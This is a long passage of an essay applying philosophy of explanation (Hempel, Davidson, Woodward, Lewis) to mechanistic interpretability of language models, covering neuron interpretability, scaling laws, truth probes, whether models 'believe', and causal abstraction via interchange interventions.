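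*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes the claim that a network computes with linear features from the claim that each of these features has a meaning people can understand. People often conflate the two. Together they imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Either could be true without the other, so evidence that a network computes with linear features doesn't justify labelling each feature with a meaning.

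### Neurons or features?

If a dictionary depends on its random starting point, it might be better to generalise about neurons instead. Anthropic researchers decided against this in 2023 because so many neurons looked like mixtures. Cammarata now treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

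Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on words with "pr", but also on strings of seemingly random characters and on some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words too, as thezvi recounts in *I Can See Everything*.

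It isn't clear how much these examples prove. With enough imagination, one can find a common theme in almost any list, and Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which AI agents describe neurons, splits a single neuron into one cluster for causation in context and another for the use of prepositions, but whether those are one job or two is partly a matter of taste.

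A description that predicts something is better evidence than a count of meanings. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model and gave them to an AI judge, which could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. But if a neuron rarely fires, a judge this accurate would still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, along with 4,995 that don't. The generalisation "If a text fits the description, the neuron will fire" would then be false for about 98% of the passages the judge picked out.

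In a stronger result about the size of activations, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in a model's main groups of neurons on each run. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So a generalisation about a neuron can sensibly begin "when this neuron fires strongly". When a neuron fires weakly, some of the exceptions to its label are easy to understand. Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron, for example, fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

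Even so, some strong activations don't fit. One of Tigges and colleagues' neurons represents Colorado but has a rare second role connected with tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability partly to predict behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A generalisation that holds for ordinary text may fail in those situations.

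Generalisations about a neuron's output are more dependable than those about its input. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds its activation times a fixed list of weights to the next step, and this rule has no exceptions. Exceptions arise in claims about what that contribution means or what the model will do as a result. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when the neuron is moved to most other layers. This supports generalisations such as "this neuron promotes 'John'", whatever made the neuron fire.

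Neurons therefore seem the better choice for generalisations within one model. Two teams with the same model have the same neurons, and using neurons introduces no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons need not be larger than circuits made of learned features. But neuron 2,760 in one network does not correspond to neuron 2,760 in another, so to compare models we have to go back to descriptions such as "neurons that promote 'John'".

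Cammarata's work on image networks suggests the generalisation that neurons have one job, with a major exception in the original InceptionV1, an old image model. Hardly any neurons in its last layer made sense. The design is a plausible reason, because after some standard improvements to it, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars where a large network had several for particular kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things more, although superposition would predict that they would.

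### What happens in training

Scaling laws look most like the laws of physics. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Doubling N shrinks the middle term by 21%, however large the model already is. No amount of training brings the loss below 1.69.

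The form of the law has held up better than its constants. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted similar curves and concluded that with ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that both should increase by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to how the earlier team adjusted the size of the training steps. The constants therefore depend on the training recipe and the data, and the law holds only for models that share the same recipe and data.

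A scaling law is also the wrong kind of generalisation for explaining "Austin". It describes a model's average loss over a huge amount of text, and that loss could be the same whether the model got this capital right or wrong. Similarly, the gas law doesn't specify where any one molecule will be.

Another generalisation is that a small network on an exact task first memorises its examples and much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues showed that in the clock network the change was less sudden than it looked. The rotation method developed gradually while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers, and the test results jumped when training removed the memorised part. The delay depended on a limited supply of examples and on weight decay, a penalty for large weights. With enough examples, the network does not memorise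 them before learning to handle new ones.

This generalisation can help explain a single output. If the half-trained network gets a new sum wrong, we can explain that the rotation method was already present but memorised answers outweighed it. The same explanation accounts for why other networks do not show the delay.

| If | then | Tested on | Exceptions | Reason for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
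| researchers add a behaviour's steering vector | the matching answer gains | one model, 36 sets of questions | about a third of questions reverse | partly known: training examples disagree |
| they retrain a network on an exact task | it learns the same general method | small networks | details vary, and some methods differ | several solutions work |
| they retrain the dictionary | it contains the same features | several language models | about 70% in the largest example | partly known: features split |
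| a token recurs | the token that followed it gains | models of up to 13 billion weights | one-layer models, early training | the mechanism needs two layers |
| a model represents a concept | the concept has one direction | many networks | circles, coding by size | some concepts are cyclic, some networks very small |
| a neuron fires strongly | it is doing one main job | Qwen3-32B | roughly 10% of poles | partly known: offshoots |
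| a model or its training text grows | loss falls along a set curve | models with the same recipe | other recipes change the constants | partly known |
| a small network trains on an exact task | it memorises first and generalises later | small networks | no delay with enough examples | memorising has no head start |

### When an explanation meshes

An explanation fits a generalisation only if its mechanism also accounts for where the generalisation holds and where it fails. The output it explains must also lie within the range where people have tested the generalisation.

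The generalisation can be false in a third of all cases and still help us check whether we have found the right mechanism and described it at the right level, because nobody derives the output from it.

The neuron that promotes "John" passes this check. The relevant generalisation is that it promotes "John" whenever it is strongly active. The questions about the password-cracking program and the Gospel are both cases of this, and in each the neuron adds the same fixed pattern, which favours "John".

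The generalisation has exceptions, and the neuron's construction explains an important one. Neurons in this model, Llama 3.1 8B, multiply two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is nearly closed, the product is close to zero. In this neuron the gate opens only when the product is negative, so the neuron subtracts its weights, which promotes "John". Positive activations are therefore tiny and don't promote the name. On some prompts the neuron will be strongly active and the model will output something else, because other neurons can outweigh its contribution. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually takes many neurons.

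Whether an explanation meshes can depend on how the neuron is described. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention "John". An explanation built on that description would cite the right neuron but still fail to mesh, because nothing in it connects the program with the Gospel.

Suppose a researcher adds the "honesty" vector in a steering experiment and the model's score for "Yes" rises. "The score rose because of the honesty vector" is true, and the researcher can prove this by running the question again without the vector. The case also falls under the generalisation that this vector favours honest answers. But if the vector has the opposite effect on a third of similar questions, the explanation doesn't mesh. It includes only the fact that the vector stands for honesty, which is equally true in the cases where the vector has the opposite effect.

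The researcher could improve the explanation by showing that the activations for the honest and dishonest answers differ in the direction of the vector on this question, like the +2 in the earlier example, and in the opposite direction on the reversed questions, like the −1. The explanation would then cover both cases, but it would be about the geometry of a particular layer rather than honesty.

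One could cheat, like Lange's runner, by narrowing a generalisation until it has no exceptions. One can avoid this by specifying the conditions under which it holds before testing it on new prompts. An explanation that meshes should let us guess which prompts will be exceptions before we run the model.

Exceptions also differ in whether the mechanism is present. Millière and Buckner borrow from cognitive science the distinction between competence and performance, on which a system can have an ability and still fail a test because something unrelated interferes. The mechanism is intact if the neuron for "John" fires but other neurons outweigh it, whereas a one-layer model that can't continue "Mrs" with the right surname by induction lacks the mechanism for doing so. An explanation has to identify correctly whether the mechanism is present, both in the exceptions and in its own case.

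The Austin explanation is somewhere in between. It falls under the generalisation that when a question gives a city and asks for its state's capital, the model works out the state first. The swap to "California" supports this, as do similar findings in two other models. But the graph also contains a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the strength of this route may vary from city to city. If suppressing the state left the answer unchanged for exactly those cities where the direct route is strong, the explanation would also account for the exceptions to the generalisation.

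## Do words like "believes" and "plans" bring in generalisations of their own?

The Austin explanation lacks a generalisation. We can supply it more quickly by saying that the model believed Austin to be the capital of Texas and wanted to finish the sentence correctly, instead of saying that two features were active. We know roughly what such a belief and desire lead to, because people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

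Researchers often use such words. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "plans" its rhymes, because features for a possible rhyme word become active before the model starts the line that could end with it. But "plans" implies more than early activity. People who plan something usually stick to it and fit their other plans around it, so anyone who takes the word seriously should expect the model to do something similar.

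### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

Hempel uses a case from 1870 to ask how a person's reasons explain an action. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, wanted a war with France. The king sent him a telegram about a conversation with a French emissary. Bismarck shortened it for publication so that the king seemed to have insulted the emissary, and France mobilised.

The philosopher William Dray thought such explanations show that the action was appropriate. Given what Bismarck wanted and believed, editing the telegram was the thing to do. Dray held that the explanation rests on a principle of action, of the form "in a situation like this, the thing to do is X", rather than on a law. Counterexamples don't refute a principle as they would a law. Even if most ministers in Bismarck's position would have left the telegram alone, editing it might still have been the thing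 to do.

Hempel replied that Dray's premises don't explain why Bismarck did it. They imply that editing the telegram would have been rational, but people often fail to do what would be rational. We have to add that Bismarck was a rational agent, at least at the time:

```
A was in a situation of type C
A was a rational agent
In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do x
-------------------------------------------------------
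A did x
```

The situation C includes the agent's aims and beliefs. Dray's principle has become a generalisation about what rational agents actually do, and the argument is an ordinary D-N explanation.

Hempel's objection applies with even more force to networks. "The model said 'Austin' because Austin is the capital of Texas" shows only that the answer was right, not why the model gave it, since "Austin" would have been the right answer even if the model had said "Houston".

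Hempel also doubts that there is always a single rational choice. Suppose you may draw a ball from one of two urns and keep it. One contains platinum and lead balls, the other gold and silver, in unknown proportions. A cautious person picks the second urn because its worst ball is silver, and an optimist picks the first because its best is platinum. Calling someone rational therefore doesn't predict their choice unless we say which policy we mean.

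Hempel treats "rational" as describing a bundle of dispositions, much like "magnetic". A magnetic bar attracts iron filings and also turns compass needles. If "magnetic" meant only "attracts iron filings", saying that a bar attracted the filings because it was magnetic would explain nothing. By using the word for both dispositions, we commit ourselves to the claim that bars which turn needles in a certain way also attract filings, which could have turned out to be false. Likewise, a researcher who says that a model "believes" something on the strength of one test is predicting that it will pass others.

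It is harder to test whether someone has a belief than whether something is magnetic, because beliefs lead to action only in combination with aims. If Henry believes the streets are slushy, he will put on galoshes only if he wants to go out, wants dry feet and isn't in too much of a hurry. Similarly, a chatbot that says Houston is the capital of Texas may believe it or may be playing a character who is bad at geography.

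Hempel thinks we shouldn't treat every action as rational, even though we can always adjust the beliefs or aims we attribute to someone until the action fits. We may have good evidence that they forgot a relevant fact or made a mistake in reasoning, especially if they were tired or rushed. But even the Bismarck case comes close to circularity. Nobody knows every alternative he considered. We could assume that he found the others less promising, since otherwise he would have chosen one of them, but that assumes he was rational, which was supposed to be a separate premise.

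### Ada's calculator

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976), agreed with Hempel that reasons can explain actions and held that they do so by causing them, but disagreed with him about the law involved. In his example, Ada presses 7, 2, 9 and the cube-root key on her calculator because she wants the cube root of 729 and believes that this is how to get it. We could express her want as a law: if Ada believes that some action will give her the cube root of 729, she performs it. Together with her belief, this law implies that she presses the keys, but it is plainly false. People often do nothing about what they want, even when they know how to get it, and nobody does everything that would work, so Ada won't also find the cube root on paper, even if she can.

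Davidson held that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them, but that law doesn't describe them in psychological terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he rejected all strict laws that connect mental states with physical states or with one another. So we can explain what Ada did without knowing the strict law that covers it. Davidson wasn't sure how much this conflicted with Hempel's view, because he accepted that we may need to know looser laws.

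Hempel likened the rational agent to an ideal gas, which suggests that he would have settled for something looser. Real gases come close to obeying the ideal gas laws when they are hot and under low pressure, and people come close to being rational when the problem is clear, the solution is fairly simple and they have time to think without distraction. But nobody can complete the list of conditions for people. So the generalisation that comes with "believes" and "wants" also holds only "other things being equal". Using these words fills the empty line for laws in the Austin explanation, but it adds new exceptions.

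### Representing and acting

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires both.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong. For example, researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They also cite evidence that a model's output depends on such internal states, that the states support sensible reasoning, and that their structure can mirror the structure of what they represent, as with colours and directions. Some theories also require representations to come from something like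 natural selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training qualifies.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about action. A model's outputs would need to be stable enough that the best explanation of them is that the model is pursuing a goal. The behaviour of language models in games suggests that their outputs are this stable, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't find this evidence decisive.

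They also say that questions about representation mainly concern the network, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that people build from it. This is awkward for a psychological explanation of "Austin", because we are trying to explain why the network gave that word the highest probability, and it isn't obvious that doing so is an action. If it isn't, Hempel's schema doesn't apply, however well the network represents Texas.

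Similar doubts arise about desires and intentions. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who defend attributing desires to language models. They list eight typical features of desire and require a system to have only enough of them. For example, something that desires an outcome tends to do what it believes will bring the outcome about, to be pleased when the outcome seems to happen, and to notice relevant information. These features usually occur together in people, so if a model had only some of them, we could predict less from saying that it "wants" something than from saying the same of a person.

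For intentions, Friedman and Duede draw on Williams, who examined the features involved in rhyming, among other things. Williams compares the model's internal states with a list of conditions for intentions: they can be abstract, can concern distant outcomes, have to fit with one another, and resist being reconsidered. The internal states meet some of these conditions, including abstraction, but not all. So "plans" may fairly describe how the model gets to its rhyme and still mislead someone who expects the model to keep to its plan when a better option comes up.

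### Looking for truth in the activations

Researchers have done more work on belief. Friedman and Duede take their conditions for belief from Herrmann and Levinstein, who require the states we call beliefs to be mostly accurate, cohere with one another, work the same way across topics and help produce the system's behaviour.

The usual method is to train a probe on a model's activations for sentences labelled true, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and sentences labelled false, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". If the probe can then sort new sentences into true and false, the model may have an internal marker for truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes on affirmative sentences in 2023, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probes failed on sentences containing "not".

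Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models have a direction for truth. Probes trained on one set of sentences worked on others, and changing a model's activations could make it treat a false statement as true or the reverse. Bürger and colleagues then found two directions that separate true sentences from false ones. The first works the same way whether or not a sentence contains a negation, while the second flips when the sentence is negated.

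Some invented numbers show how two such directions could have misled the early classifiers:

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Flipping direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Suppose a probe adds the two numbers and classifies a sentence as true if the sum is positive. It gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated sentences wrong, so it classifies "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as both true. More training on affirmative sentences would never expose this problem. Anyone who took the probe's readings for the model's beliefs would conclude that the model constantly contradicts itself. But a probe that used only the general direction would classify all four sentences correctly.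 The early classifiers' failure on negation was therefore evidence against calling what they had picked up "truth", but it didn't show that the model had no marker for truth.

"Truth" may still be the wrong label for the general direction. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe might be picking up what is reasonable, or what experts widely believe, since nearly the same sentences are true, reasonable and widely believed by experts. To separate these properties, researchers would need sentences that have some of them but not others, such as popular misconceptions. The choice of categories also mattered with Othello-GPT, where classifying the squares by colour gave very different results from classifying them by whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede conclude that there is no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

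### Believing and accepting

Their main argument is that probes can't separate belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A treasurer may think a charity's donations will probably hold up but draft the budget as if they will fall. She accepts for the budget that they will fall, without believing it. Belief changes with the evidence but stays much the same from one situation to the next, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake.

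Acceptance also guides action, can occur in many areas of life and has to be fairly consistent, so it would pass most of the tests for belief. A chatbot helping with a novel in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Berlin has to accept this while it writes. If a probe then registered "the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" as true, we wouldn't know whether the model believed it. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study what models do in many realistic contexts, while varying the evidence and the practical stakes. They would keep the mechanistic tools but stop treating them as enough on their own.

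Friedman and Duede are right about a probe trained and tested on one kind of sentence. But the problem seems to be more the choice of sentences than probing itself. Researchers could run the same probe during a quiz, a novel and a medical consultation and check whether its reading changes with the stakes. They say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, which is fair, but that doesn't make it impossible.

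Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs and aims either. As with Henry's galoshes, the same answer is compatible with many combinations of belief and aim, and the activations may help us choose between them.

Davidson would have expected to learn less from the activations. *The Material Mind* (1973) describes an imaginary machine called Art that talks like a person and whose workings we know completely. We could find out exactly which sights lead Art to say "That's a whale". But to know what Art means by "whale", we would have to know what it would say on learning that the animal was not a mammal, which depends on what it means by "mammal", and so on. We would have to interpret the whole pattern of what Art says, just as we do with people. Taking Art apart would let us work out what it would do in any completely specified situation, but wouldn't give us general laws about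 its behaviour. Someone who has all of a language model's weights is in a very similar position.

Being able to take the machine apart, which Davidson considered an unimportant shortcut, is quite important for language models. A researcher can change an internal state and ask the model the same thousand questions before and after, whereas a historian can't change one of Bismarck's beliefs and run 1870 again. The researcher still has to interpret the resulting pattern, as Davidson said, but has far more evidence to work with.

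### Words that assume less

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks we can explain much of what models do without deciding whether they believe anything. For Yetman, a system represents something if an internal state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

Carrying information is too weak a condition on its own. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about which ink the printer had in stock. The causal condition rules out the idle unit h₃ in the network N, even though h₃ carries the same information as h₂.

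Yetman wants representations in an explanation because they show what many cases have in common. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes, and a nerve-by-nerve account would explain each one differently. If the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers them all. An explanation that gives a language model's complete computation has the same problem as the nerve-by-nerve account, because the computation is different for every wording of a question. Yetman adds that unity isn't the only thing that makes an explanation good, since "what happens, happens" would be the most unified explanation.

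Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a limited use of "knows". A program with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in its database has explicit knowledge. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and its answers don't show which of these it uses, if either. *Tacit* knowledge, an idea Budding takes from the philosopher Martin Davies, lies between the two. Nobody can simply read off the rule, but it describes an internal structure that affects what the system does. Davies didn't think neural networks could have tacit knowledge.

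Budding gives what she calls preliminary evidence that such words can bring in generalisations of their own. It includes a study by Meng and colleagues, who located what seemed to be a model's representation of where the Eiffel Tower is and changed it from Paris to Berlin. The model then also changed its answers to related questions, saying, for example, that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The model now "knows" something false, so this isn't knowledge in the everyday sense. But using the word lets us predict that a single change will alter many answers together, which we couldn't expect if the model merely conformed to a rule.

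"Represents" and "tacitly knows" bring in weaker generalisations than "believes" does, and using them doesn't require assuming that the model is a rational agent, or even that it wants anything. Researchers can test these weaker generalisations with the tools they already have.

### Two accounts of one answer

We could say that swapping the "Texas" features for "California" features made the model believe Dallas was in California. Someone who believed that would name Sacramento, as the model did, but would also expect Dallas to be in the Pacific time zone and to have California's governor. If the same swap changes those answers too, the two accounts support each other. We can predict the answers from the belief and use the features to explain how it produces them. Both accounts would then fit the same generalisation, including where it holds and where it fails.

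If the swap changes only the capital, the accounts compete, and the psychological one fails because it predicted changes that didn't happen. They can also compete over how the model reached its answer. Dray thought we could explain even a snap decision by the calculation the person would have gone through with more time. Hempel objected that a calculation nobody went through is a fiction and can't explain anything. He suggested that a skilled driver acts from habits that took deliberation to learn but no longer need it. So if a chatbot says it worked out the state and then recalled its capital, but the graph shows that only the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" mattered, we should reject that account of the answer even if the reasoning it describes is flawless.

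The claim that the model wanted to answer correctly is compatible with the graph but not connected to it. A model with that aim could use the two-step route, the shortcut or both, so the claim doesn't help us choose between them, and we can't tell from the graph whether the model had that aim. To connect the two, we could ask the model to name a wrong capital. If it believes Austin is the capital of Texas and only its aim has changed, some internal state should still represent Austin as the capital while the model says "Houston".

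## How do experiments on a network support claims about what would have happened?

If the model answered "Austin" because of its "Texas" features, it presumably would have answered something else without them. But "without them" can mean several things. For example, the small network N outputs h₁ − 2h₂, which is 0 when both of its inputs are 1. What it would have output otherwise depends on what we suppose had been different.

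- If the *prompt* had been different, say 1 and 0, N would have output 1.
- If an *activation* had been different, say h₂ at 0 and everything else as it was, N would have output 2.
- If the *weights* had been different, say −1 instead of −2 for h₂, N would have output 1.
- If the *training* had been different, we can't tell. N's formula says nothing about how a network comes to have these weights.

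In a language model, each of these counterfactuals needs its own experiment. The prompt is the easiest to change. Researchers often use minimal pairs, which Millière and Buckner describe as sentences identical except for one feature. If we change "The keys to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinet" and the model switches from "are" to "is", then whether the noun was singular or plural made the difference. But this doesn't show how that difference affected the output inside the network. Researchers have to change activations to find that out, by ablation, patching or steering.

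Researchers can test what would have happened with other weights by editing them, as in the experiment that changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower. This counterfactual is slightly odd because Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so a model with other weights is strictly another model. Each edit also tests only one of the endless ways the weights could differ.

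Training is the hardest to vary, because someone has to train a new model. Millière and Buckner mention models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. These models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, so their ability did not depend on having seen examples of such agreement. Nobody retrains a large commercial model to test this kind of claim, so most claims about what such a model would have learned from other text remain untested.

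Evidence for one of these counterfactuals can be poor evidence for another. Suppose a model stops outputting "Austin" when we switch off its "Texas" features. A model trained without such features might still answer correctly. Ablation removes features that the finished network has come to depend on. Training without them would have adjusted the rest of the network, perhaps by strengthening the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

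Most experiments in mechanistic interpretability change activations, so the rest of this section is mainly about them.

### Laws, nearby worlds and interventions

Hempel used counterfactuals to tell laws from accidents. Goodman explained why laws support counterfactuals by treating a counterfactual as a condensed argument. Nobody struck a certain dry match, but "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" is true because the lighting follows from the striking, a law about matches, and facts such as the match's dryness. When we suppose something that didn't happen, we keep the laws but not the accidental generalizations. If we suppose that Robert Crocker, who has hair, had joined the Greenbury School Board, we give up the claim that all its members are bald.

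Goodman couldn't find a way to specify which particular facts we may hold fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual. In his example, a dry match was never struck and didn't light. If we hold fixed the fact that it didn't light, along with the law that dry matches light when struck, we can argue that if someone had struck the match, it would have been wet. To block this argument, we have to know that the match would still have been dry if struck, which is another counterfactual.

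In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong result for "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war", because a world where Nixon presses the button but the signal fails resembles ours much more than a world destroyed by war. Lewis replied that a world can be closer to ours without resembling it more overall. In the closest world, history matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. A tiny violation of our laws of nature (a "small miracle") then leads him to press it, and everything afterward follows those laws. Stopping the signal would take a second miracle and still wouldn't remove every trace of what Nixon had done.

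Woodward evaluates claims about what would have happened by considering what would happen under an intervention, so he doesn't need to rank possible worlds. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause one. The finger sets the reading directly and breaks its usual connection with the air pressure. So on Woodward's account, it's false that there would have been a storm if the reading had been lower.

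The counterfactual "if the 'Texas' features had been inactive" raises the same problem. These features are usually inactive because the prompt is about somewhere else, in which case the "Dallas" features would be inactive too. Lewis and Woodward would both set this case aside and instead keep the prompt and the earlier layers as they were, change the features, and let the later layers run as usual. Researchers do this when they patch or ablate. The change corresponds to what Lewis called a miracle, but here it is an ordinary event in which a program overwrites some numbers.

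Networks suit Woodward's account unusually well. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that they are closed systems that researchers can observe and control completely. A researcher can set one activation to any value, leave everything else alone, and repeat the run on the same prompt as often as necessary. This makes it easy to find out what would have happened after one particular change. Predicting the effects of other changes also requires knowing what the changed activation stood for, which is harder to determine.

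### Does a hidden state hold a sum?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give it in its general form. The 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. Perhaps the network adds the first two and then adds the third. To test this, we need:

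1. An algorithm with variables and rules. Here S = x + y, and the output is S + z.
2. A map from the variables to parts of the network. It might assign S to certain neurons in the second layer, and it specifies which of their activations count as S = 9, which as S = 10, and so on. Parts without a variable don't appear in the algorithm.
3. An interchange intervention, or swap. We run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the part assigned to S. Then we run it on another input, the base, and overwrite that part with the recorded activations. We do the same to S in the algorithm.
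4. A comparison of the two outputs.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). Normally the output for the base is 6. In the algorithm, the swap changes S from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the two agree on this swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree:

accuracy = swaps with the same output ÷ swaps tried

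With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of these pairs, and also on the swaps for z, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

A single swap shows surprisingly little. In this example, each number in the source is 3 higher than the corresponding number in the base, so the network would also output 12 if the state held y + z, since 1 + 11 = 12. A source with less regular numbers separates the possibilities:

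| What the state holds | Output after swapping in (4, 5, 6) | Output after swapping in (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

Checking that a network answers correctly can't replace these tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that computes "and" correctly on all four possible inputs. But its output differs from the obvious algorithm's on 6 of 32 swaps, so its accuracy on them is 81.25%.

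A probe can't replace these experiments either. It might well detect z in the state that supposedly holds x + y, but if the sources (4, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 0) both lead to 12, the network isn't using that information about z there.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other functions. Researchers therefore often swap values along directions in activation space instead of swapping whole neurons. In distributed alignment search, they train a rotation of the layer's axes until swapping the values along a few of the new axes has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Because this procedure searches for a match with the algorithm, it can find one by chance, so researchers have to check the result on new inputs.

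In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, on the addition task until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had added them all. Between those layers, the description on which it had added the first two numbers fitted better than those using other partial sums, but it didn't fit perfectly at any layer. The model seems to move gradually from one stage to the next, and at different layers for different inputs.

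### Prices and pies

GPT-2 small had special training for its task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to study a model without such training, Alpaca, which has 7 billion weights. The researchers gave Alpaca a price range and an amount and told it to say "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. It was right 85% of the time.

One hypothesis was that Alpaca checks whether the amount is above the lower limit, stores the result and then checks the upper limit. Suppose the base has a range of $2 to $7 and an amount of $5, so the answer is "yes". The source has a range of $4 to $8 and an amount of $3, which is too low. If the hypothesis is right, copying the stored result from the source to the base should make Alpaca say "no", even though $5 is between $2 and $7.

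Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | Best agreement | Agreement with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit first | 90% | about 50% |
| Check both limits separately | 86% | about 50% |
| Measure the distance from the middle of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Store the range as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

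The last column is important. A score of 72% sounds respectable until one learns that swapping arbitrary directions gives about 60%.

A more recent study, *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), chooses its swaps more cleverly. It asked how models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The usual view was that a model finds the position of the right clause and then looks up the answer there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected two other mechanisms. A model might look for the name given in the question, or it might already have a pointer to the answer.

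To separate these possibilities, they used a source with the pairs rearranged: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. The base asks what Tim loves and the source asks what Ann loves. They copied the state at the last token from the source to the base. If the state holds a position, it points to the second clause of the base, and the model should output "jam". If it holds the name Ann, the model should output "ale", and if it holds a pointer to "pie", the model should output "pie". If copying the state has no effect, the model will still output "tea".

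All three mechanisms mattered. With 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. For one of the smallest, they wrote a formula that combines the three mechanisms. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every item on the list the same probability.

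### What does 90% agreement show?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions and compared the formula with those averages. The 0.95 they describe as 95% agreement measures how closely the formula matches the averages, not the share of swaps it predicts correctly. A formula can predict averages very well and still be wrong about many individual swaps, so the result supports a statistical claim.

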